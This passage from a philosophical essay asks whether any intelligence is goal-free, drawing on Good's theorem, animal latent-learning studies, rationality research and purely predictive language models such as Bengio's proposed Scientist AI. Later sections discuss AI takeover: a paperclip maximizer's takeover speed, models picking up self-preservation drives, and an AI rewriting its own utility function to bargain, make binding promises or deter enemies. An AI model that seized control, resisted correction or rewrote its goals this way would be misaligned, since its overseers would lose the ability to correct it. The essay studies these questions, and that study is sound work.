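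Yet it is still evidence about the weather. If it reads high and the person still thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, they have made a mistake, even though the mistake does them no harm. The reading would support a chance of 0.2 just as well if they were staying indoors all day. An instrumentalist could reply that the reading might be useful for some other decision, but we can suppose there isn't one, as with the dying Max.

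### Good's theorem

The forecast had some value and the barometer had none, but neither could have had negative value. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, getting free information before deciding never lowers an agent's expected utility. It raises expected utility unless the same option would be best whatever the agent learned.

This is because, whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it would have done anyway, so its best option after learning is at least as good. If this is true for every possible finding, it is also true on average.

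As Neth explains in *Rational Aversion to Information*, the theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent always maximizes expected utility, and its utility function doesn't change.
- The information is true and free, so that the agent has the same options afterwards and every outcome is worth as much as before.
- The agent's choice doesn't affect the facts that determine how well each option turns out, and isn't evidence about them.
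- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization. This means that after learning E, its new probability for anything will be its old probability for that thing given E.

Neth thinks nobody should be certain that they will update correctly, since even a rational person might have a stroke. Suppose the person with the umbrella fears drawing exactly the wrong conclusion from the perfect forecast. They would then carry the umbrella on dry days and leave it at home on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. If they think the chance of this is more than about 39 percent, they should refuse to hear the forecast. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

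*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, describes a case much like Kelly's film. Someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and can first read a summary that reveals the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 4 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, the reader picks the novel and gets 10. After reading the summary, they would pick the biography and get 6. The summary is excellent evidence of who the villain is, but it is worth −4 to the reader because it lowers the novel's value, and so it isn't free in Good's sense.

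So information that supports a belief can have positive, negative or no value. Good's theorem is about whether to *get* evidence, and it assumes a rule for how an agent should respond to evidence it already has. In the barometer case, a person who ignores the reading decides just as well as one who takes it into account, so usefulness can't explain why only the second has responded correctly. This counts against a possible separate argument, that conditionalization is correct because it leads to better decisions.

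### Why inquire, and what to believe

Part of the dispute between Kelly and the instrumentalists comes from confusing whether to look into something with how to judge the resulting opinion. Whether to look into something depends on what a person wants, including what they are curious about. Leite rightly says that on many subjects it would be pointless to form an opinion even with strong evidence available, and that nobody is irrational for not forming one. But once a person forms an opinion, its quality depends on the evidence.

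Grimm describes someone who idly counts the specks of dust on a desk, loses track and decides there are eighteen. The person had no need to count them, and a wrong answer will do no harm, but the belief is still poorly supported. One could say that the person became interested in the number by starting to count. That would explain why they counted, but even a strong interest in the number would not make a careless count better evidence.

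How much effort to spend on a question is also a practical matter. A doctor should check a dose more carefully than a quiz answer, because a wrong dose would do more harm. Her goals determine how much evidence she should collect, but not how strongly that evidence supports each answer.

### Is it a goal-free skill?

The ability to form beliefs based on evidence is clearly *usable*, and it was very probably *selected*, since animals that misjudged where predators were would have left fewer descendants.

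On the *used* reading, the answer depends on whether we consider one use of the skill or the skill as a whole. The man watching the mystery wasn't trying to get anything by identifying the murderer, and he would have preferred not to. But he uses the same ability to cross the road safely and find his keys. Like the chess skill of the woman in the park, the ability serves his goals on most days but didn't this time.

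The case is much stronger on the *governed* reading. How strongly the butler's remark points to the butler doesn't depend on what the viewer wants, or on whether anyone wants to know. A defender of Häggström could reply that truth is the aim of belief, as checkmate is the aim of chess. But if people agreed to play suicide chess instead, good moves would become bad ones, whereas if they agreed to aim at false beliefs, the remark would still be just as strong a clue. They would also need the same skill to work out what the evidence supported, so that they could believe the opposite.

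A defender of Häggström's view could still insist that truth is a goal even on matters where nobody wants it, but that would make the view true by definition. If a goal has to be something that somebody wants, forming beliefs on the evidence is a goal-free skill on the *governed* reading. It is also a stronger counterexample than reflection on final goals, because it doesn't require moral realism. Nor does it require Kelly to be right that Max has a reason to believe his colleague, since instrumentalists like Willoughby accept that Max's evidence supports the belief.

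## Have animals or people shown learning or reasoning without a goal?

The man who couldn't help solving the murder mystery uses the same ability to find his keys, so his case doesn't show that people have cognitive skills they never use for a goal. Experimenters can test this more directly by taking away a reward and seeing whether an animal still learns. Psychologists have done this with rats since the 1920s.

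### Rats that learned without food

Edward Tolman thought animals could learn without a reward, though many psychologists of his time believed they could not. In 1930, he and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze over 17 days and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11.

According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group, which first found food on day 11, did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Each rat ran the maze only once a day, so a single meal had made the difference. If rats needed a reward to learn, according to Ormrod (2008) in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, the third group should have made no progress until day 11 and then improved gradually, as the first group had when it was new to the maze.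 Ormrod adds that the third group went on to do better than the first.

Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the 10 days without food, but had no reason to use what they knew until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman claimed that the learning itself doesn't need a reward, but he still thought that once an animal has learned what leads to what, it acts to get the result it wants.

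### Was something else rewarding them?

The rats that never found food also improved a little, which suggests that they had some reason to reach the end of the maze. Perhaps they wanted to get out, since the experimenters removed them when they got there. This small reward could have taught the rats the route, and food could then have given the third group a better reason to take it. Or rats may have a drive to explore, and learned the maze by satisfying it. Either way, they would have had a goal other than food.

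Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found that they often overstated the results of latent learning experiments. Two common errors were claiming that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and claiming that behaviorist theories can't explain the results. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a caption from another textbook, says that the third group had learned a lot by day 12 "even though they had never received reinforcements". But the group had eaten on day 11, and the caption doesn't address whether leaving the maze was a reward.

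*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats only got used to being confined, while others explored the maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later be. This earlier experience significantly affected how the rats learned once there was food. Ending each run at the future food site is a good way to teach the route, but it also makes it harder to rule out that being removed from the maze was a reward.

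The evidence for Tolman's idea that rats form a map of their surroundings is mixed. In another experiment, he blocked a familiar path to food and offered the rats 18 others, and they most often chose one that led roughly straight to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) combines the results of later attempts to repeat the experiment and finds that it replicates poorly. The only light in Tolman's room was also a lamp behind the food, so the rats might have just headed towards the light. This casts doubt on whether rats learn a map of a maze, but not on whether they can learn without food.

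### Mice that could leave when they liked

A more recent experiment avoids the problem of removal. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected each mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left the mouse alone for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water only at one dead end. Another ten had food and water in their cages and would find nothing in the maze. The researchers excluded one of these because it barely entered the maze.

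The thirsty mice learned the way to the water after about ten drinks. But the mice with nothing to find spent almost as much time in the maze, 44 percent of the night compared with 47 percent. They also searched it just as well. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this by counting how many dead ends a mouse visited, including repeats, before it had seen half of them:

**Efficiency = 32 / (visits needed to see 32 different dead ends)**

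A perfect searcher never visits the same place twice and scores 1. A mouse that turned at random would need about 139 visits and score 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the others 0.384, or about 83 visits for both groups.

This comes close to meeting the *used* test, because the mice explored equally well whether or not they wanted water, but it rules out only water as the goal. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that mice find patrolling rewarding in itself, and presume that its purpose is to check for new resources and threats. The mice kept exploring all night. If they had wanted only to learn the layout, they might have stopped once they knew it, but wanting to know whether anything had changed would have given them a reason to continue.

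Exploring this well may also take less intelligence than it seems to. The mice tended to keep moving forward and to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse that followed a few such habits, without remembering where it had been, was about 87 percent as efficient as a real one. The return journey is a better example of learning. On their first trip, most mice went to a dead end and then returned directly to the entrance, often by a different route. They had learned something about the maze in a single visit, but they used it for a goal, which was to get home.

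### Harlow's monkeys

Solving a puzzle takes intelligence more obviously than wandering around a maze does. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues put a mechanical puzzle in the cages of four rhesus monkeys. To open it, a monkey had to remove a pin, undo a hook and lift a hasp, and it got no reward for opening it. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle with the parts already undone. After 12 days, the first group was much better at opening the puzzle than the second.

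Harlow then added food to the puzzle, and the experienced monkeys did worse. Perhaps they went straight for the part that covered the food and stopped doing the steps in order. If they had solved the puzzle earlier in the hope of food, adding it should have encouraged them. So food probably wasn't their goal earlier, but the result shows that their performance depended on what they were trying to get.

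Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, which would make opening the puzzle its own reward. This explains little if the only evidence for the drive is that monkeys open puzzles. The same problem arises with exploration. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* (2024) points out that researchers often treat an animal's exploration as a sign of curiosity, which makes it difficult to test whether curiosity causes exploration. People can say how curious they are before they explore, so researchers can measure their curiosity and exploration separately.

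### Is finding out a goal?

Some researchers describe curiosity as seeking information without a goal. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) instead starts from the idea that knowledge is naturally attractive, and quotes a common definition of curiosity as "the intrinsic desire to know". By that definition, a curious animal has a goal, which is to gain knowledge.

Whether curious learning has a goal depends partly on what "goal" means. Wanting to know something for its own sake is a final goal, just as wanting paperclips for their own sake is, so curious learning is goal-free only if "goal" means something like food or money. But as with any hidden goal, there has to be evidence of the desire besides the learning itself, such as what the animal will give up to satisfy it.

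*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that measure whether animals seek information they can't use. An animal chooses between two options, each followed by a short wait and then either food or nothing. Only one option comes with a signal that immediately reveals whether food is coming. The signal can't change the outcome, and the option that provides it often gives less food. Pigeons and starlings still choose that option when the other gives food five times as often. At that ratio, an animal that always chose the signal might get 10 meals in 100 choices when it could have had 50.

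It looks as though the birds are paying 40 meals for knowledge they can't use. Ajuwon and colleagues discuss several explanations:

- **They want to know.** Uncertainty is unpleasant, or information is rewarding in itself. In people and macaques, brain cells that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information.
- **They like good news.** A signal that always comes before food becomes attractive, and animals choose the option that sometimes produces it.
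- **They are foraging.** In the wild, a bird that learns there is no food coming can go and look elsewhere. The same tendency misfires in a laboratory, where leaving doesn't help.

Pigeons seem uninterested in signals that clearly announce only bad outcomes, which suggests that good news matters more to them than knowledge. Rats prefer the informative option even when no obvious signal announces food, but they give it up if they must sacrifice too much for it. One species of goldfish showed no preference. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the most convincing evidence for human-like curiosity in other animals comes from rhesus macaques, the species Harlow studied. So it is reasonable to think his monkeys wanted to find out how the puzzle worked, or at least to open it.

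None of these explanations makes the birds' choice a goal-free skill. The birds have a goal if they want to know, and also if they like good news, because then they are after the signal. If the foraging explanation is right, evolution selected the habit because it used to bring in more food. That isn't the same as the bird's own goal, but the habit gets in the way of eating in the laboratory, so it isn't a skill the bird is exercising well.

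Play is a similar case. A child who builds a tower and knocks it down doesn't need the tower, but building it and knocking it down may be what she wants to do. Ajuwon and colleagues cite research in which adults who were free to explore a set of online games did so in a way that maximized their learning. Infants also look longest at the patterns they are learning from fastest. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes evidence that people become more curious when they expect to learn something, and finds that the effort they expect to put in doesn't affect their curiosity. We would expect this if learning were a final goal, since finding out that a holiday is expensive doesn't usually make someone want it less, even if they decide not to go.

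Incidental learning is a better candidate, because the animal isn't trying to learn anything. Ajuwon and colleagues mention that Eurasian jays pick up details of their surroundings incidentally and can recall them more than 24 hours later. A jay may not want this information when it acquires it, even out of curiosity. But jays also have to find food they have hidden, and they presumably use the same memory to do it. As with the man and the murder mystery, the ability serves a goal even though one use of it doesn't.

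On the *governed* reading, maze learning is goal-free in the same way as forming beliefs on the evidence, whether or not anyone fed the rats. Whether a passage leads to a dead end doesn't depend on what a rat wants, so what the rat learns about the passage can be right or wrong even if the rat never uses it. This kind of skill therefore isn't limited to people. Harlow's puzzle is more like chess, because lifting the hasp last is correct only if the aim is to open the puzzle.

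### Intelligent people who reason badly

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West distinguish the abilities that intelligence tests measure from rationality, which includes both acting effectively on one's goals and believing what the evidence supports. Intelligence tests don't directly measure either part of rationality. If people who score well on these tests are no better at pursuing their goals, that might seem to suggest that intelligence isn't instrumental.

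*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies, which found that many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. One is the framing effect, in which people favor an operation more when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die. Another is the sunk-cost effect, as when someone sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* says that myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of one's own opinion, is "virtually independent of intelligence" among university students.

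Other biases do depend on ability. For example, Stanovich and West found that people with higher scores were less prone to probability matching, which means guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. Suppose people have to guess the next color of a light that is red 70 percent of the time and green otherwise, in no particular order. Many guess red about 70 percent of the time.

- Guess red 70 percent of the time: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent correct
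- Always guess red: 70 percent correct

Here a more intelligent person is more likely to find the better way to reach the goal. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) also note in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning.

The Cognitive Reflection Test falls between these extremes. Its questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the tempting price for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct price is 5 cents. Several studies have found correlations of 0.40 to 0.45 between this test and measures of cognitive ability, which means the two share only about 16 to 20 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation).

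The true correlations may be higher than these studies suggest, because most participants were students. A reader of lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011), which drew attention to the results, quoted Stanovich and West's own warning that university samples contain too many people of average and above-average ability. Similarly, height would seem less important in basketball to someone who had studied only professional players. The use of students probably doesn't explain all of the results, since some correlations were close to zero even though students still vary a good deal in ability.

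These results are a good reason not to treat an IQ score, or the factor g, as a measure of how well someone pursues their goals. But a weak correlation between two abilities shows only that people who are good at one aren't necessarily good at the other. Typing speed probably has little to do with how good a novelist is, yet novelists type in order to write novels. Similarly, a person could pursue their goals every day using the reasoning that intelligence tests measure, and still make poor decisions because they don't notice when a problem requires it. In many of the framing studies, each participant saw only one version of the question, so nothing alerted them to the inconsistency.

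The correlations also can't show whether people use their intelligence to pursue a goal during a test, and most test-takers presumably want to do well. To test that, researchers would have to change what people want and check whether they reason equally well, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with thirsty mice.

The *governed* reading divides Stanovich and West's tasks in a way that their correlations don't. Sitting through the dull film is a mistake only because the viewer would rather be doing something else, but a person who ignores how rare a disease is when interpreting a test result has misjudged the evidence, whatever they want.

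## Do AI systems that only predict show intelligence without a goal?

When rats and monkeys learn, a hidden want such as curiosity might always be driving them. Language models are a simpler case because their developers choose what shapes them. In the first stage of training, a model only predicts text, and some researchers think it has a great deal of skill but no goal at this stage.

### How a model learns to predict

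Developers show the model the beginning of a passage, and it gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be parts of words.) They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it would have given the word that actually comes next a slightly higher probability. They repeat this over a vast amount of text.

The loss measures how badly the model did. For a single word:

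**Loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)**

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if the probability was only 0.05. Training lowers the average loss.

Suppose that after "the sky was", writers put "blue" 70 percent of the time and "grey" 30 percent. The average loss depends on the probabilities the model gives:

- 0.7 for blue, 0.3 for grey: 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61
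- 0.9 for blue, 0.1 for grey: 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76
- 0.5 for each: 0.69

The model gets the lowest loss by giving each word a probability that matches its true frequency. The loss doesn't favor blue skies over grey ones, and it doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful.

Predicting a chess game is also different from trying to win it. If a text records a game between beginners, and a beginner would probably give away the queen on the next move, a good predictor gives that blunder a high probability. The predictor may need to identify good moves in order to predict strong players, but its predictions depend on who is playing.

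### No preference between outcomes

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues think that a predictor of this kind isn't pursuing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a system that sorts things into categories) has no such preference if it only learns to match the frequencies in its data, but the paper adds that it does if its developers give one category twice as much weight as another.

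Suppose 30 percent of mushrooms with a certain appearance are poisonous. An ordinary classifier does best by reporting 30 percent. If mistakes about poisonous mushrooms count double in training, it does best by reporting 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent. The number now reflects a wish to avoid poisoning, but that wish seems to be the developers', so the unequal weighting may not be enough to show that the classifier has a preference. Training that favors no outcome is a more convincing reason to deny that a system has preferences.

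### Is low loss the model's goal?

A defender of Häggström could say that the model does have a goal, which is to keep its loss low. Training does reduce the loss, but good predictions alone don't show that the model itself has that goal.

A system that wanted low loss should make its text easier to predict when it can, perhaps by steering conversations towards stock phrases. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI trying to maximize the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. Ordinary training on text gives a model no practice at this, because the text already exists and no prediction can change it. After training, the model predicts just as well even if the developers stop calculating the loss.

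The goal could instead belong to the developers, who want a product, or to a user who wants help with a letter. In that case the model doesn't have the goal itself, just as a calculator doesn't have the goal of the accountant using it.

A model might also pick up goals from the people who wrote its training text, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that models trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. A model that continues a hostage's letter will probably plead for freedom. If it would continue the kidnapper's letter just as readily, the plea is better evidence of what hostages write than of what the model wants. But the model could still have a drive that shows up whatever the text is about.

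### Functions without goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin makes an argument that doesn't depend on how a model behaves. He contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. His example of a supervised system is AlexNet, which learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Its label for one image has no effect on which image it receives next.

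His example of a reinforcement learner is a program that taught itself Atari games. For each situation s and action a, it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow. After each move, it corrects the estimate using this error:

**Error = R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)**

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action there. γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key gives no reward but lets the player open a door worth 10 points, and γ is 0.9. If the program values the door at 10 and the key at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so it raises its estimate for the key and eventually learns to pick up keys because they lead to later rewards.

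Butlin thinks that for a system to have a goal, its learning process must respond to how its outputs affect later inputs and to how well a whole sequence turns out. The image classifier AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, and can perform it well or badly. But it has no goal, because its learning doesn't respond to what its outputs lead to.

He reaches the same conclusion about language models trained only to predict. When people use one to write a page, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so planning ahead might help. But its own words never affected its input during training, so it had no chance to learn to exploit this.

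Butlin's argument makes a system's goals depend on its history. Suppose developers used supervised learning to train a system to copy every move of the Atari program. By Butlin's account, only the original program would have a goal, and he accepts this result. MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses only behavior, so it would give both systems the same score. Butlin also says that people use the word "goal" in several ways, and that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

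The line between the two kinds of training may be less sharp than Butlin suggests. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that both language models and game-playing agents learn by supervised learning, broadly understood as learning driven by evaluative feedback. He thinks they differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. Butlin could reply that this is the difference he cares about, because the Atari program has to act to get its feedback.

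### What reinforcement adds

After the prediction stage, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's whole answers. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by further training its language model GPT-3 on people's judgments of the model's answers.

An early sentence can now earn reward because of what it leads to, so this training seems able to meet Butlin's conditions for having a goal. He thinks a system that acquires a goal this way still has it after training stops. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learners can act for reasons if they use a model of their surroundings to search ahead.

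This later training builds on what the model has already learned. A chatbot that chooses an argument likely to please its user relies on what it learned about people by predicting their writing. If Butlin is right, it acquired that knowledge before it had any goal and now uses it to pursue one.

A predictor can also be used to pursue a goal without reinforcement. Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain that a program could repeatedly use an untuned model to predict what a person with a certain goal would do next, and then do it. The combined system would pursue the goal even though the model only made predictions.

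### The Scientist AI proposal

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a powerful AI that explains and predicts but never acquires goals. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data and works out how probable each is. The other uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

The Scientist AI differs from a language model in what it predicts. A language model trained on many letters containing the words "you can trust me" learns that people write this. The Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate whether the writer can be trusted.

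In their view, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could do little except give probabilities. It would learn from fixed data and keep no memory from one question to the next. Each question would have only one correct probability, so the system couldn't choose between correct answers based on their effects.

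Forecasts that affect the outcome complicate this plan. If an AI predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true, but a reassuring forecast might also have come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the forecast. They also expect a theory with a hidden agenda to take longer to describe, and every 10 extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable before considering the data. They acknowledge that the danger still needs more research.

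Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from donors, to develop the idea, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero published the safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a mathematical framework for AI that predicts honestly without pursuing goals of its own.

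The safety case proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the predictors that training could produce would do this, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

The proof leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It also relies on separating facts from people's claims, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for doing this but no finished algorithm. In November 2026, Be Giant said researchers were still building the AI. LawZero holds that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. That may be true, but nobody can yet test it on a very capable system of this kind.

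### Choosing what to compute next

Hard reasoning seems to require more than prediction. A mathematician looking for a proof can't try everything, so she has to decide which approach to pursue and when to abandon it. Those decisions are good if they help her find a proof. An AI that made such decisions well would apparently be choosing means to an end, even if it never acted on the outside world.

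The 2026 safety case describes a system that can answer immediately or first use an "Explainer", which generates statements to consider, such as an outline of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how probable these statements are and what they imply for the answer. Anything that needs agency, such as creative thought, goes into separate program code that people can inspect.

This may make the system safer, but the objection still partly holds. Even if the Predictor has no goal, the whole system selects its next step to get a better answer.

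The same is true of choosing experiments. The Scientist AI would favor those with high expected information gain, the amount by which they should reduce its uncertainty. The old barometer in the umbrella example was of no use to its owner, but it would reduce uncertainty about rain by about 0.018 bits on average, so a system that chose by information gain would have a slight reason to read it. Such a system doesn't need a practical use for what it finds, but it still seeks knowledge, which is a goal if a curious animal's desire to know is one.

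An older method shows that a search can succeed without aiming at its destination. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method kept networks that brought the robot closer to the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, kept networks that took the robot somewhere new, however far that was from the exit. In a hard maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the usual method in only 3.

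So aiming directly at an objective can be a poor way to reach it. But novelty search isn't a good example of intelligence without a goal, because it replaces one target chosen by its designers, getting near the exit, with another, behaving in a new way.

### Do agents need a model of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach many goals must have learned to predict its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

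Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, including a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

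Given these assumptions, someone could work out the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it chose. If P is the true probability of some transition, then:

**Error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )**

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501.

The proof can be illustrated with a robot pushing a sticky door that opens 70 percent of the time. We let the robot choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. A perfect robot chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or less and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. We can infer from where it switches that the probability is near 70 percent, so the rule it follows must contain that information.

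Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe their whole environment, and shows that less general agents must contain a model too.

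None of this shows that a system with a world model must have a goal. A printed table of how often the door opens is a model of the door, but it has no goal. The table isn't intelligent, but a system that worked out those frequencies from observations might be, even if it had no preference about whether the door was open or shut. Richens and colleagues describe planning as combining a world model with a goal to decide how to act. Two robots with opposite goals could use the same model.

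However, such a system may be easy to turn into an agent. Butlin imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to each message it might write. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations, it could choose its words for their effects.

The theorem partly supports Häggström, because it shows that learning to reach goals can produce a great deal of general knowledge. But the same knowledge is useful for many goals, and its accuracy doesn't depend on any of them. For example, the door opens 70 percent of the time whatever the robot is trying to do.

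### Is prediction enough for intelligence?

Even if a predictor has no goal, it is a counterexample to the claim that all intelligence is instrumental only if its skill counts as intelligence. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) say that intelligence requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They think a purely predictive model lacks motivation because it doesn't rank anything as good or bad. They don't require a system to invent its own goals, so they accept that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. Joseph Chen also considers prediction insufficient, because he thinks intelligence requires an ability to benefit from it.

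In a *Nature* commentary in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes a reader's quotation of their claim that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as answering accurately but only when asked.

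The reader, Will Conner, thought this was too hasty. He found it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. If so, a system that only answers questions couldn't be generally intelligent, however good its answers were.

The oracle comparison doesn't settle what "general" should mean, so Conner has a point. Müller and Cannon would probably agree with him, since they include reflection on goals in general intelligence. But Häggström's claim covers *all* intelligence, so an oracle with no goal would be a counterexample even if its intelligence weren't general. Ma and Narayanan's definition rules out such a counterexample, but only by making motivation part of what "intelligence" means, much as Legg and Hutter built reward into their formula.

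Current chatbots are also poor evidence about systems that only predict, because most have been trained further with reinforcement learning. A chatbot that does nothing until a user writes to it may still have a goal, such as earning a high rating with every sentence it writes.

### Applying the four readings

Text prediction is *usable*. It was also *selected*, because training kept weight changes that lowered the loss, and lowering the loss served the developers' goals.

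If Butlin is right, a model trained only to predict never uses its skill for a goal of its own. On the *used* reading, that makes it a better candidate for intelligence without a goal than the man who solved the murder mystery. Its skill also seems to take some intelligence, since such models can write fluently and perform difficult language tasks. But the model may have picked up human drives from its training text, and prediction may not amount to hard reasoning unless something also chooses what to work out next.

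On the *governed* reading, people chose the task of predicting the next word, as they chose checkmate as the aim of chess, but they didn't choose how often writers follow "the sky was" with "blue". The accuracy of a prediction of 0.7 depends on that frequency, not on what anyone wants. If developers asked for the least likely word instead, the model would need the same probabilities to find it. This argument applies to the Predictor's estimates but not to the Explainer's choice of which proof to try, which is good or bad only relative to the aim of answering the question.

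## If a goal-free skill exists, does the argument for existential risk fail?

If working out what the evidence supports is a cognitive skill that serves no goal, then Häggström is wrong that all intelligence is instrumental, and the first part of his summary of Müller and Cannon is true. That alone wouldn't defeat the argument for existential risk. According to his summary, their case also requires that such skills make an agent worse at achieving its goals, and that this stops an AI from, for example, turning the world into paperclips.

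### Do goal-free skills get in the way?

Some skills go unused. A paperclip maximizer that could solve any murder mystery, but never came across one, would make just as many paperclips without that ability.

Other goal-free skills are very useful. The best candidate, forming beliefs on the evidence, helps with almost any goal. It is goal-free on the *governed* reading, but a paperclip maximizer that is good at it will find more iron ore and make fewer mistakes in its factories.

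A skill can also take up time. If the maximizer couldn't help spending one hour in every hundred on moral philosophy, it would make about 1 percent fewer paperclips. But this would barely reduce the risk, since a takeover that would have taken 100 days would take about 101.

Only a skill that changes the agent's goal could make a big enough difference. If the maximizer reflects and decides to preserve ecosystems instead, it will make far fewer paperclips. But it will still be just as able to make them, in the way that someone who gives up chess for the violin still knows how to play chess. The change serves the machine's new goal at the expense of its old one. So Müller and Cannon's argument depends on reflection directing the AI's abilities toward something safer, not on reflection weakening them.

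### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

Changing a goal can even help achieve the old one. In Häggström's example, a kidnapped paperclip maximizer gets a mountain of paperclips by agreeing to care about ecosystems. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe several less dramatic cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*.

- **Promises.** An AI offers Alice a reward for her help. Once she has helped, it will have nothing to gain by paying, so she doesn't believe the offer. If it visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she will help.
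- **Bargaining.** Two agents have to agree on how to split $100, or they both get nothing. An AI that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, because the other agent would rather have $20 than nothing. If both agents do this, neither gets anything.
- **Enemies.** A paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents, so it openly changes itself to find green paperclips unbearable. Its enemies make green paperclips to hurt it, and these are still paperclips.

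In all these cases, the AI expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goals.

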